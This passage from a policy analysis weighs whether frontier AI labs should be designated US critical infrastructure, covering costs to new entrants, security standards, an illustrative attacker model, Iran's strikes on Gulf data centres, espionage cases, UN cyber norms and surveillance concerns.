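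Anthropic suggested something similar three years before ARI. Its *Frontier Model Security* (2023) recommended treating advanced AI as "something akin to 'critical infrastructure'" and making it a special subsector of information technology, so that labs and agencies would cooperate more closely against well-funded attackers. Anthropic also wanted government contracts to require a colleague's approval before any employee could reach sensitive systems, and said that regulators might eventually need to make such measures compulsory. It was already introducing the practices it recommended, which is relevant to Stigler's argument. But it asked for a subsector, which the Secretary of Homeland Security could create without the president, as happened with elections.

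By March 2025 the wording had changed. In its submission on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, Anthropic (2025) urged the government to treat powerful AI as a "critical national asset". The phrase has no legal definition and does not bring a lead agency or a duty to report. OpenAI's October letter concentrated on tax credits, manufacturing loans, energy and permits. Both documents are consistent with companies wanting the government to regard them as important and help them build, but they are weak evidence that the companies are seeking formal status. CyberScoop reports that the cloud computing industry, which supplies the labs, has sought a designation of its own.

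### Duties, and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Supporters reply that designation also brings duties. The reporting law CIRCIA applies to the designated sectors, and Mercatus cites a 2023 Senate bill from Republican John Thune and Democrat Amy Klobuchar that would have let the Commerce Department enforce standards on AI used in critical infrastructure. Mercatus opposes this trend of tying regulation to the designation because it thinks the definition of critical infrastructure is too loose. If the trend continues, a lab that sought the label for prestige could become subject to laws passed after it was designated.

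After the 2008 crisis, Congress let a council of regulators name financial companies whose failure could threaten the whole system. These companies had to accept Federal Reserve supervision and stricter rules, and some fought the label because of those burdens. MetLife, an insurer, sued and won in 2016. GE Capital, a lender, sold off much of its business and persuaded the council to release it the same year. If a lab welcomed a critical infrastructure sector for AI, officials could therefore infer something about how demanding the lab expected the sector to be.

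Importance also does not guarantee goodwill. In February 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon were in a dispute over contract limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. According to press reports, the Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act to force the company to drop the limits. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon declared it a supply chain risk, a procurement law category created for suppliers through whom an adversary might sabotage or spy on military systems.

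The armed forces were relying on Anthropic's models at the time. ARI's report cites press accounts that the military used Claude in the operation that captured Venezuela's president, and that the model was central to the campaign in Iran in early March, after the declaration. The dispute also interfered with other work. In April, when agencies were deciding how to respond to Mythos Preview, several people declined to discuss the matter with Axios because of the pending litigation.

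Built In's *What Happens When Private AI Becomes National Infrastructure?* (2026) interprets the feud as a struggle over whether companies or the state should set the limits on a strategic technology. That reading reverses the prestige argument, because a government that depends on a lab has more reason to control it. But one dispute with one administration cannot show how designated labs would usually fare. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement within a day of the breakdown, so the government's view of each company mattered more than the industry's importance.

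An AI sector would not have given Anthropic a defence, because the procurement law makes no exception for members of a designated sector.

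## Costs and advantages: established labs against new entrants

Every lab in a designated sector would share the prestige. The entrenchment argument makes a narrower claim, that designation would burden the companies trying to reach the frontier more than the labs already there, or would help them less. This could happen in four ways:

- **Security costs.** Much security work costs a small lab about as much as a large one, so it takes a larger share of the small lab's money.
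- **Standards.** Established labs sit on the council that drafts the sector's standards and shape them to suit themselves.
- **Buyers.** Government agencies and large companies prefer designated suppliers.
- **Capital.** Investors and lenders expect the government to rescue an important lab, so they charge it less for money.

Security costs and the drafting of security standards matter mainly once a standard becomes compulsory, which would take a statute or a contract. But buyers and investors could react to the designation alone.

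### A fixed cost at three sizes of company

A hypothetical security programme costing every lab $100 million a year would equal 200 per cent of revenue for a lab earning $50 million, 20 per cent for one earning $500 million and 0.2 per cent for one earning $50 billion.

Measuring the cost against revenue overstates the burden on well-funded start-ups, which cover their expenses with investors' money. Safe Superintelligence, a lab that OpenAI's former chief scientist co-founded in 2024, had raised $3 billion by April 2025 without selling a product. The illustrative programme would cost it about 3 per cent of that sum each year.

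In its 2024 rule for certifying that defence contractors protect sensitive information, the Pentagon estimated that an independent assessment at the middle level would cost a small contractor about $105,000 every three years and a larger one about $118,000. These figures exclude the cost of the security controls themselves, which contractors were already required to have. The top level adds 24 controls meant to resist state-backed hackers. The Pentagon estimated that these would cost a small contractor $2.7 million up front and $490,000 in recurring spending, and a larger one $21.1 million up front and $4.1 million in recurring spending.

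The table spreads the top level's cost over three years and assumes that the recurring part falls due every year.

| Programme | Cost per year | Company earning $50 million | Company earning $500 million | Company earning $50 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative programme | $100 million | 200% | 20% | 0.2% |
| Pentagon's top level, larger contractor | About $11 million | 22% | 2.2% | 0.02% |
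| Pentagon's top level, small contractor | About $1.4 million | 2.8% | – | – |

The Pentagon's figures are probably too low for a lab because they are for networks that hold documents, whereas a lab has to protect its weights while thousands of chips are using them. The highest published figure comes from Nevo's essay *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, which sets out IFP's proposal and says that full-scale data centres at SL5, the top of RAND's scale, would need "tens of billions in funding". But that sum pays for whole data centres, and an ordinary one-gigawatt site already costs nearly $40 billion, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on national AI capability. The extra cost of securing such a site could be a small or large part of the total.

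The Security Industry Association (2025), a trade body, says that physical security has traditionally taken 1 to 1.5 per cent of a data centre's building budget, which covers land, power and cooling but not chips. For a $10 billion building, that would be a one-time cost of $100 million to $150 million. This is a rough lower bound for SL5, which also requires shielded rooms and racks, tamper-protected chips and a network with no outside connection.

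### Computing power as the larger barrier

None of these security costs looks decisive next to the cost of training. *Sovereign by necessity?* estimates that training programmes for the 2026 generation of frontier models cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and projects $1 billion to $3 billion per model by late 2027. It also cites an estimate that the cost of the final training run has grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020. The illustrative $100 million for security would add 3 to 10 per cent to the cost of one late-2027 model, so an entrant that can raise the money for training can probably cover security too.

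The AI Now Institute observed in 2025 that the list of leading AI companies had hardly changed in two years, although challengers such as Stability AI and Inflection AI had once seemed likely to disrupt it. No designation or binding security standard existed in that period. The institute attributes the incumbents' lead to their control of data, computing power and money.

Security could still be the larger barrier for a company with a cheaper model. A lab that spent $50 million on training would pay twice that for the illustrative programme. Whether a security rule shuts out entrants therefore depends heavily on whether it applies to models well behind the frontier.

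Some security costs grow with the size of the operation, such as shielded racks, which a lab needs in proportion to its chips. The cost of delay also grows with size. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimates that opening a year late would cost an illustrative 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its life. If secure construction took a year longer, large and small builders would lose money roughly in proportion to the size of what they were building.

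The same estimate shows how designation could favour established labs even without a security rule. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) wants one lead agency both to coordinate faster permits and to choose the systemically important entities. If officials gave fast permits only to those entities, each year saved on a 100-megawatt site would be worth five times the illustrative annual security bill. Entrants would wait longer for permits and build later than their designated rivals.

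Other barriers have little to do with price. A lab has to press for security features while a chip is still being designed, and Nvidia is more likely to listen to a customer that buys hundreds of thousands of chips than to a start-up, although the start-up can buy the finished chip later. The draft SL5 standard also requires large transfers of weights between buildings to be made on encrypted physical media, which Thiergart and colleagues concede may make it infeasible to train a model across several sites. A lab with its own large campus could cope better than one that rents capacity from several cloud companies.

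Shared facilities would help entrants, because a start-up could use a secure site without paying for all of it. Nevo proposes that the government own the SL5 data centres and run them with private partners, as the Energy Department does with its national laboratories. But if only designated or systemically important labs were allowed in, the facilities would strengthen the incumbents.

### Evidence from Europe's data protection law

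Economists have measured the effect of compliance costs on small companies most closely in the case of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the European Union began to enforce in May 2018. It applies to companies of almost any size that handle Europeans' personal data, and fines can reach 4 per cent of worldwide turnover.

*Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracked which outside technology companies more than 27,000 leading websites used for services such as advertising and audience measurement. In the week after enforcement of the GDPR began, the websites' use of these suppliers for EU visitors fell by 15 per cent. Websites were more likely to drop small suppliers, so market concentration rose by 17 per cent, and the shares of Google and Facebook grew. Both overall changes had faded by the end of 2018, but the effects lasted in advertising,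 the category regulators watched most closely.

Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, found a more lasting effect. They followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. GDPR led about a third of them to leave the store, and the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. The estimate relies heavily on the timing of the law, so other changes to the store in the same months could explain part of the fall.

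Both studies suggest that a binding rule can hurt small companies more than large ones. They provide little evidence about a designation without binding rules, since the GDPR has regulators and fines. The comparison with apps also fits frontier labs poorly. One person can write an app for almost nothing, so even a modest compliance cost can make it not worth publishing, but the same cost would be a tiny share of the budget of a company training a billion-dollar model. App developers are more like small companies that build products on someone else's model. ARI's proposed sector includes the platforms that deliver AI to customers, so a standard for the whole sector could apply to some of these companies.

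### Who drafts the standards

Much of the drafting has begun without a council, and established labs have been well represented in it. Thiergart and colleagues thank four people from Anthropic, OpenAI's security chief and several former Google executives, among others, for help with their SL5 draft. Their list of contributors, which they describe as unfinished, includes nobody from a newer lab. It does include people from young companies that sell security products and would gain customers from a strict standard.

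Incumbents with influence over a standard can make it expensive to meet, to keep rivals out, or lenient, to save themselves money. The power grid provides some evidence of leniency. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study of security rules in other industries, cites a GAO review which found that the grid's industry-written cyber standards did not fully cover recognised best practice. A lenient standard would be a small barrier to new entrants, but it would also give labs little protection against spies.

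The form of a standard can matter as much as its strictness. Some standards prescribe particular controls, while others set a goal and let each company work out how to reach it. Mitch and colleagues found that flexible goals require staff who can assess risks and write a security plan, and small companies may lack such staff. Small medical providers, for example, struggled to complete the risk assessments required by the American health privacy law. Prescriptive rules are easier to understand and cheaper to plan for, though they may demand a control that a small lab doesn't need. Established labs have large security teams, so they would have reason to prefer flexible goals even if they didn't want to exclude anyone.

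Nevo points out that a lab falls behind its rivals if it is the only one investing heavily in security. A common standard for all frontier labs removes that disadvantage and helps careful entrants as much as careful incumbents, which the entrenchment argument tends to overlook. CISA's director could reduce the risk of one-sided drafting by using the power under ANCHOR-CI to seat some newer labs on the council.

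### Government and corporate buyers

Designation would cover the AI industry as a whole, so it would not by itself give buyers a list of designated labs. The closest thing is the register of systemically important entities, which CISA is expected to keep private under NSM-22. A lab on the register might tell its customers, but many large buyers already favour the leading labs. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, although AI was not a designated sector.

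If designation led to a security certificate, buyers would have a clearer reason to favour labs that held one. FedRAMP, the federal programme that authorises cloud services for government use, shows how this can help established suppliers. Mitch and colleagues report that it has struggled to keep up with the number of companies seeking approval, so a newcomer can lose sales while it waits. Some agencies have used services that lacked authorisation. Many small businesses, particularly start-ups with fewer than 50 employees, also say that the Pentagon's rules on classified information and cybersecurity make it hard to enter the market. The government offers them free advice and training, but they still have to pay for upgrades, assessments and staff.

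A certificate can also help a newcomer. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), argues that a standard would let companies prove their security to investors, insurers and customers. A bank considering an unfamiliar lab now has little to judge it by except its name. The GDPR study suggests that such customers may favor established suppliers, because websites facing new legal risk dropped small suppliers more readily than they dropped Google and Facebook. An entrant with an independent certificate might keep these customers, provided it could get assessed quickly.

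The barrier could also affect the labs' suppliers. Nevo suggests that the government consider lists of trusted suppliers, and Thiergart and colleagues want labs to buy from approved manufacturers and pass security requirements down to subcontractors. Both measures address a real danger, since a spy can tamper with a component before it arrives, but they would also make it harder for a new chip company to win its first large customer.

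### Cheaper capital

Lenders charge a company less when they expect the government to repay them if the company fails. Economists have tried to measure this advantage for banks, and their results depend heavily on the year. The International Monetary Fund estimated in 2014 that the implicit subsidy to the most important banks was worth up to $70 billion in the United States in 2012, and up to $300 billion in the euro area. A 2014 study by the US Government Accountability Office used 42 statistical models to compare the interest that large and small bank holding companies paid on their bonds. All 42 showed an advantage for the larger companies in 2008 and 2009, but more than half showed a disadvantage for them from 2011 to 2013.

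In *The End of Market Discipline?*, Acharya, Anginer and Warburton estimate that the largest American financial companies had an average borrowing advantage of about 0.3 percentage points between 1990 and 2012. For a company with $10 billion of debt, that would save $30 million a year, which is useful but small next to the cost of a frontier model. In 2009, when weaker companies had difficulty borrowing at all, the advantage passed 1.2 points, or $120 million a year on the same debt.

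Labs might gain less than banks did from a belief that they are too important to fail. They have raised much of their money by selling shares, and a rescue usually protects lenders better than shareholders. When the government rescued the insurer AIG in 2008, it took a stake of nearly 80 per cent. The belief that labs would be rescued would therefore help most where borrowing is heavy, as in data centre construction. It would also need to be credible, and the White House's AI adviser publicly ruled out a bailout in November 2025. A designation would give lenders a reason to doubt that promise, but so would the size of the investments alone.

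### MetLife and GE Capital

The financial companies that regulators placed under Federal Reserve supervision after the 2008 crisis are the closest precedent for a label that carries duties. The Financial Stability Oversight Council designated AIG and GE Capital in July 2013, Prudential that September and MetLife in December 2014. If the label had been a net advantage, these companies should have wanted to keep it.

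In March 2016 the judge struck down MetLife's designation, finding that the council had not assessed how likely the company was to get into trouble and had refused to consider what designation would cost it. MetLife's shares rose about 5 per cent that day. Investors evidently thought the burden of supervision outweighed any benefit from an implied government guarantee.

To end its designation, GE Capital cut its assets by more than half and relied less on short-term borrowing. Its parent, General Electric, also wanted to concentrate on manufacturing, so the designation was only one of its reasons for selling. The council ended AIG's designation in 2017 and Prudential's in 2018, which left no company designated under this power.

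These duties fell only on a few very large companies. Smaller insurers stayed outside the Federal Reserve's supervision, which if anything gave them an advantage. An AI designation would at first bring no comparable duties. If Congress added some, duties on the whole sector could burden entrants, as the GDPR did, while duties on only the largest labs could put those labs at a disadvantage.

### Size thresholds

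Lawmakers usually protect small companies with a size threshold. The proposed reporting rule under CIRCIA would generally exempt companies that are small under federal standards, which vary by industry. When CISA published the proposal, a software publisher counted as small if its annual revenue was no more than about $47 million. New York's RAISE Act sets its threshold at $500 million in annual revenue and applies only to companies that train very large models. The table applies both thresholds, and the highest of three tiers that Mitch and colleagues propose, to four companies that train frontier models.

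| Threshold | Earns $50 million | Earns just over $500 million | Earns $50 billion | Start-up with no revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed CIRCIA rule | Covered | Covered | Covered | Probably exempt |
| New York, over $500 million | Exempt from the main duties | Covered | Covered | Exempt from the main duties |
| RAND's top tier, by computing power used in training | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |

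CIRCIA's low threshold should do entrants little harm, because filing a report is cheap. CISA estimated that the proposed rule would cost about 316,000 organisations $1.4 billion over 11 years, or roughly $400 a year each on average. A requirement to run a $100 million security programme would need a much higher threshold, or would have to increase gradually with revenue. If a law required that programme of every lab with revenue above $500 million, a lab that crossed the threshold by one dollar would have to spend 20 per cent of its revenue on it.

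Some companies stay just below the size at which extra duties begin. French labour law imposes such duties on employers with 50 or more workers, and Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, found an unusual number of French companies just below that size. A lab could similarly stay below a revenue threshold by delaying sales or booking revenue through a partner. Duties that rise in steps would reduce the incentive to do this.

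Thresholds can also exempt a company whose failure matters. In 2018 Congress raised the size at which American banks automatically face the strictest rules from $50 billion in assets to $250 billion. Silicon Valley Bank, which had about $209 billion, failed in March 2023, and the Federal Reserve partly blamed lighter regulation in its review. Revenue is an even worse guide to which AI companies matter. A start-up with no sales may hold weights that a foreign government badly wants, and an intelligence service that cannot get into a large lab will look for a smaller one.

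Computing power is a better test, and Mitch and colleagues base their tiers on it. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations would have to defend against states and undergo regular audits and government hacking tests. Developers between 10²³ and 10²⁶ would have to meet baseline controls and be audited yearly. Even developers in the lowest tier would have to register their models and certify that they met the baseline, which Mitch and colleagues suggest could match SL3. That would be a heavy demand on a small company with a modest model, and it is the clearest entry barrier in the proposal. Mitch and colleagues do suggest capping fines at about 2 per cent of annual revenue.

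A fixed threshold also goes out of date. According to RAND's report on protecting research insights, the computing power needed for a language model to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. At that rate, a developer could match a 10²⁶-calculation model two years later with an eighth as many calculations, and would then fall outside the top tier. Regulators would have to revise the threshold regularly or judge models by what they can do.

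### Developers that publish their weights

Rules written to keep weights secret are poorly suited to open-weight developers, which let anyone download their models. Thiergart's talk *Security* sets open weights aside as "a whole other situation". An open-weight developer would still need to protect a model during training and make sure that users download an unaltered copy. But its security costs should be lower than a closed lab's, because it has no secret weights to protect after release. That would make publishing weights attractive to an entrant in a heavily regulated sector.

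A badly drafted statute could remove the option of releasing model weights openly. Mitch and colleagues suggest that a regulator might set the goal of stopping sophisticated state attackers from gaining unauthorised access to weights. A company that publishes its weights has authorised everyone's access, so it would comply with the wording but defeat the purpose. If the regulator enforced the purpose instead, it would in effect ban open release above the threshold. California's law avoids this problem by covering only unreleased weights.

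Open-weight developers would also have a weaker claim to the benefits of designation. The legal definition of critical infrastructure depends on the harm that disruption would cause, and copies of a published model keep running on other people's computers after its developer is attacked or goes bankrupt. Officials would therefore have less reason to prioritize the developer for help. Buyers would also care less about its status, because they can run the model on systems they already trust.

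Foreign competition makes a security statute harder to draft. Mitch and colleagues warn that strict rules could favor competitors in countries without similar ones, such as China. Chinese labs publish the weights of many of their models, so American customers could still download those if the statute discouraged American companies from releasing their own. Exempting open release would remove that discouragement, but it would also let a foreign intelligence service download an American frontier model for free while closed labs paid heavily to keep theirs from the same service. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that closed models are more capable on average, which limits the damage for now. If an open model reached the frontier, a security standard could not settle whether to allow its release, and Congress would have to decide.

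## Whether designation marks labs out as targets

Designation is public, so foreign governments would see it. Some critics think it would put labs in more danger, because a president who says that losing the AI industry would debilitate the country also tells adversaries where to strike. The critics can be right only if the announcement makes attackers value a lab more as a target, or draws their attention to a company they would otherwise have overlooked.

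### The attacker's calculation

Suppose that an attacker acts when the expected gain is greater than the expected price:

P × V > C + R

P is the attack's chance of success, V is the target's value to the attacker, C is the cost of the attack, and R is the retaliation the attacker expects, allowing for the chance of not being caught. The figures in the table are invented and in arbitrary units.

| Target | V | P | P × V | C | R | C + R | Attacked? |
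|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous lab, no designation | 100 | 0.3 | 30 | 10 | 5 | 15 | Yes |
| Famous lab, label only | 105 | 0.3 | 31.5 | 10 | 5 | 15 | Yes |
| Famous lab, real defences and a credible threat of response | 105 | 0.2 | 21 | 15 | 8 | 23 | No |
| Little-known supplier, unlisted | 20 | 0.3 | 6 | – | – | 15 | No |
| Little-known supplier, listed | 60 | 0.3 | 18 | – | – | 15 | Yes |

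The famous lab is already worth twice what it would cost to attack, so a slightly higher value doesn't change the attacker's decision. Deterring the attacker takes both better defences and a credible threat. With better defences alone, R stays at 5 and the gain of 21 still exceeds the cost of 20. With a credible threat alone, the gain of 31.5 far exceeds the cost of 18.

The objection has force for the supplier. It might make a cooling controller that every large AI data centre uses but few people outside the industry know about. Once an official list identifies the supplier as a bottleneck, its value to an attacker passes 50, the point at which an attack becomes worthwhile. Cutting the attacker's chance of success from 0.3 to 0.25 could make the supplier an unattractive target again, so a listing that came with effective help need not leave it worse off.

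The model treats each target separately, but a state has a limited number of skilled hackers, and a lab that improves its defences may divert them to a rival. The terms also differ by type of attack. For a spy who expects to go unnoticed, R can be close to zero, while a government that bombs a data centre in Virginia should expect a war. A lab can therefore be a good target for theft but a bad one for sabotage.

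### Iran's attacks on data centres

Iran's 2026 war with the United States is the clearest case of a state openly choosing AI-related targets. On 1 March Iranian drones struck three Amazon sites in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, which the American Security Project calls the first publicly confirmed military attack on data centres capable of running AI. The strikes disrupted banking, ride-hailing and payments across the Gulf for more than 24 hours, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). CNN's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026) reported that by early August the two sides had attacked at least five data centres in the region, one of them Iranian. Hindustan Times' *Amazon's AWS unable to restore Bahrain cloud facility, one UAE data zone* (2026) reported that in September Amazon still could not restore its Bahrain facility or one of its zones in the Emirates.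 Some customers' data was permanently lost, according to Markovic's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026).

Iran published its own target lists. Early in the war its Revolutionary Guard named 29 technology sites in the region, including some owned by Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palantir. It later called 18 technology companies "legitimate targets", according to w.media's *Iran directly threatens Stargate UAE* (2026). On 3 April a Guard general released satellite images of Stargate UAE captioned "Nothing stays hidden to our sight". He threatened to strike the Abu Dhabi campus, which OpenAI is building with several partners, if the United States bombed Iranian power plants. In October the state broadcaster Press TV was still warning, in *Inside America’s $2 trillion digital footprint in West Asia* (2026), that AI facilities would be at risk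 if the war resumed.

Iran did not need an American list of sectors to choose these sites, which were outside the United States. After striking the Bahrain site again on 21 July, Iran said that Amazon provides cloud services to American military intelligence. Amazon is one of the companies sharing a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract. Andrew Reddie, a public policy professor at Berkeley, told CNN that from Iran's point of view Amazon "might as well have an American flag painted all over it".

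Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) likewise attributes the targeting to American sponsorship of the sites and their military use. If that is right, a defence contract makes a lab more of a target than belonging to a designated sector would. That is a drawback of using Pentagon contracts to impose security standards, though the leading labs already have such contracts.

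The attacks came first and prompted calls for the label. Jabbour's World Economic Forum article *When data centres become targets* cites the March strikes as a reason to treat AI infrastructure as critical. American election systems got the label only after Russian hackers had probed them. Going without the label has not protected space companies either. The United States has never made space a critical infrastructure sector, yet Montgomery told Congress that China and Russia have both asserted that commercial space systems can be legitimate military targets. Russia hacked an American satellite company at the start of its 2022 invasion of Ukraine.

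### Attempts to steal from AI companies

Thieves also targeted AI companies before anyone campaigned to make AI a critical infrastructure sector. In 2022, Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, began copying secrets about the chips and software the company uses to train its models. A jury convicted him in January 2026 of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He is appealing, and in October the State Department sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

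On 30 September 2026 OpenAI found a recording device plugged into a television in an executive conference room. The FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer, a Saudi national. *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device* (Tucker, 2026) adds that the company had evidence he planned to place more devices, but no sign that he had taken model weights or source code. The government has charged him with trying to intercept conversations, not with espionage, and has not said whether he was working for a state, according to a Washington Post report quoted in Slashdot's *Saudi OpenAI Employee's Arrest Revives Fears US Tech Companies Are Hiring Spies* (2026).

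Attackers also target people around the labs. *Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says* (Stan, 2026) describes a China-aligned group that impersonated a former White House official and an Anthropic employee to steal AI policy experts' passwords.

The largest documented campaign involves distillation, which requires no break-in or theft of model weights. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI accuse six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, of training their own models on answers extracted from American ones. The agencies allege millions of exchanges since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a weaker charge than government direction. OpenAI made its own accusation against people associated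 with Moonshot in September, but Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, notes that the company offered no hard evidence.

None of these cases is a confirmed theft of model weights by a state. Together they show that the leading labs' value is already known, so foreign intelligence services could learn very little from a designation.

Attackers can also read about the labs' weaknesses. On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3 on RAND's scale, too low to stop a capable state. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). But in its August risk report, Anthropic had described state attackers who chain together previously unknown software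 flaws as "out of scope" for its safeguards.

### Public sectors and secret lists

Designating an AI sector would make the sector's name public, like those of the existing 16, but not the lists that would interest an attacker. The government's list of priority assets is classified, and the Congressional Research Service gives only totals, including 88 assets in the top tier in May 2021. NSM-22's register of systemically important entities is also meant to stay private. Designation would therefore mark the supplier in the table as a target only if a list leaked or the company advertised its place on it.

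Secret lists sometimes leak. In December 2010 WikiLeaks published a 2009 State Department cable listing foreign sites whose loss would harm the United States. The sites included landing points for undersea cables, a cobalt mine in the Congo and factories making medicines, and the public had never heard of many of them. A State Department spokesman compared the publication to handing al-Qaeda a list of targets. No attack on a listed site is publicly known to have resulted from the leak. That is mildly reassuring, although attackers would have no reason to reveal how they chose their targets.

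Keeping a designation list secret protects suppliers more than labs, because anyone could guess which labs are on it. Secrecy helps suppliers less if attackers can find them without a list, and some can. Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group that infiltrated American infrastructure, compromised about 200 organisations, according to the American Security Project. One was the electricity and water department of Littleton, a small town in Massachusetts, where the hackers stayed for ten months. Utilities were already a designated sector, but no one would have found Littleton through a published list.

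### Security plans in one government store

A more practical danger is the security records that designation could lead the government to collect. A lead agency that assesses labs' security, or inspects them under a later statute, would have documents showing where each lab keeps its weights, who can access them and which defences are unfinished. A hacker who broke into the agency would learn every lab's weaknesses at once.

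Between 23 and 26 January 2024 a hacker broke into CISA's Chemical Security Assessment Tool through an Ivanti remote-access device and installed a program for controlling the device. The tool held the surveys, vulnerability assessments and security plans that high-risk chemical plants had to submit, along with personal details of people the plants had sent for terrorism checks. A few days earlier, on 19 January, CISA had ordered other federal agencies to protect themselves against flaws in Ivanti's products. In June it told the plants that the files were encrypted and that it had found no evidence of stolen data, but that it could not rule out unauthorised access. CISA still held the plants' files at the time of the intrusion, although its authority to run the chemical programme had lapsed six months earlier and it could no longer inspect the plants.

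The problem extends beyond CISA. American officials suspect that hackers tied to China breached several agencies with the help of an AI tool called Artex, and reached sensitive networks used by the CIA and the FBI, according to AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026).

In the model, stolen security plans raise P and lower C for every company whose plans are in the store. The well-defended lab in the table has only a small margin. If its stolen plan raised the attacker's chance of success from 0.20 to 0.22, the expected gain would pass 23 and the lab would be worth attacking again. Real margins are unknown, but a standard meant to stop states has to cover its own records as well as the weights. The agency could have inspectors read the most sensitive plans at the lab and keep only their conclusions, and it could delete records once it no longer had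 a legal use for them.

Voluntary designation would create less of this risk than mandatory inspection, since a lab could decline to hand over its plans. The incident reports required by CIRCIA would create some of this risk even if AI were not designated as a sector.

### The UN norm and the threat of retaliation

Supporters of designation see the signal to foreign governments as a benefit. CSC 2.0, the think tank that campaigned to make space a critical infrastructure sector, argued that designation would send a message at home and abroad about the security of space. In the model, this argument concerns R, because an attacker who knows that the United States regards a target as vital should expect a harsher response.

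The main international rule cited for this claim dates from 2015. A United Nations group of experts from 20 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed that no state should conduct or knowingly support cyber operations that violate its obligations under international law and intentionally damage another country's critical infrastructure or impair the services it provides to the public. That December, the General Assembly called on all members to be guided by the group's report. The rule is voluntary and has no penalties.

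A lab gains less from this norm than supporters suggest. A later UN group confirmed in 2021 that each country decides which infrastructure is critical, so the United States could already claim protection for labs as part of the information technology sector. A separate sector would make that claim clearer. The norm also covers only cyber operations. Drone attacks fall under the law of armed conflict, under which a civilian building becomes a lawful target when it makes an effective contribution to military action and attacking it offers a definite military advantage. Whether a lab's data centre met that test would depend on what it does for the armed forces, not on its US designation.

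The norm forbids damage and disruption but not espionage, so sabotaging a model that hospitals or banks rely on would violate the norm, but copying its weights would not. Volt Typhoon is harder to classify because the hackers gained the means to cause damage but, as far as anyone has reported, have not used it.

A pledge between China and the United States in September 2015 comes closer to covering theft. Each country promised not to hack to steal intellectual property for its own companies' commercial benefit. This would apply to a lab whether or not it belonged to a designated sector, but it leaves out theft for military purposes, and a state could easily claim a military purpose for taking a frontier model. The security company FireEye found in 2016 that Chinese break-ins had fallen sharply, but the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge and soon after the United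 States indicted five Chinese officers for hacking. In late 2018 a senior NSA official said China had gone well beyond what the agreement allowed.

The norm's record on damage is no better. In December 2015, the month of the General Assembly's vote, Russian military hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers, and a year later they caused another outage in Kyiv. No state is publicly known to have caused a comparable outage in the United States, but fear of American military power explains that at least as well as the norm does.

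In June 2021 President Biden made the most direct attempt to use the American sector list as a deterrent, giving Vladimir Putin a list of the 16 sectors and telling him they should be off limits. Three months later an FBI official said there was no sign that Russia had acted against the ransomware gangs working from its territory, although Russia arrested members of one gang the following January. Another gang, BlackMatter, had promised on its website not to attack certain kinds of critical infrastructure, but in September 2021 it hit New Cooperative, an Iowa grain business, and rejected the company's argument that it was part of the food supply. BlackMatter decided for itself what counted as critical, even though criminals have more reason than an intelligence service to avoid attention.

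Retaliation also depends on knowing whom to punish. Lee (2026) argues in *Dark models* that AI is making Chinese cyberattacks harder to detect and punish, which would lower R for every target, designated or not. If R for the well-defended lab fell from 8 to 4, the total deterrent would drop to 19, below the attacker's gain of 21. Sanctions like those on Ding's business network raise R, and the State Department imposed them even though AI was not a designated critical infrastructure sector.

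## Use of the status against protesters and critics

Some critics worry more about how American police and intelligence analysts would respond to a designation than about how Iran or China would. The argument comes mainly from Daniel Boguslaw, an investigative reporter who writes for the left-leaning magazine The American Prospect. In *Anthropic Is Building a Predictive Surveillance System to Monitor Activists*, Boguslaw (2026) argued in September that designation would give labs more of the intelligence that federal agencies produce and embolden them to influence what those agencies regard as a threat. People who now campaign against data centres might start campaigning against AI itself and find that officials had branded them extremists.

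In November Boguslaw reported that, according to unnamed sources, the designation would serve "largely to step up surveillance activities on individual critics", because companies and federal law enforcement could exchange more information about US citizens. He was criticising a proposal by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which asks only for intelligence on threats to AI. How much surveillance that involved would depend on what counted as a threat and who decided.

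### From a lab's security desk to a police bulletin

Boguslaw fears a feedback loop in which a lab's security staff collect threats, angry posts and protest plans, and pass some to the police or to a fusion centre, where agencies pool intelligence. Analysts there write an assessment and circulate it to other agencies. The lab's staff read it, look harder for whatever it describes, and report more. Analysts who hear about protesters mostly from the companies being protested against may adopt those companies' view of them.

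States and localities run 80 fusion centres. The Brennan Center says that these include selected private-sector representatives as well as police and first responders. It also says that DHS gives the centres money, staff and federal intelligence without ensuring that they use these resources appropriately.

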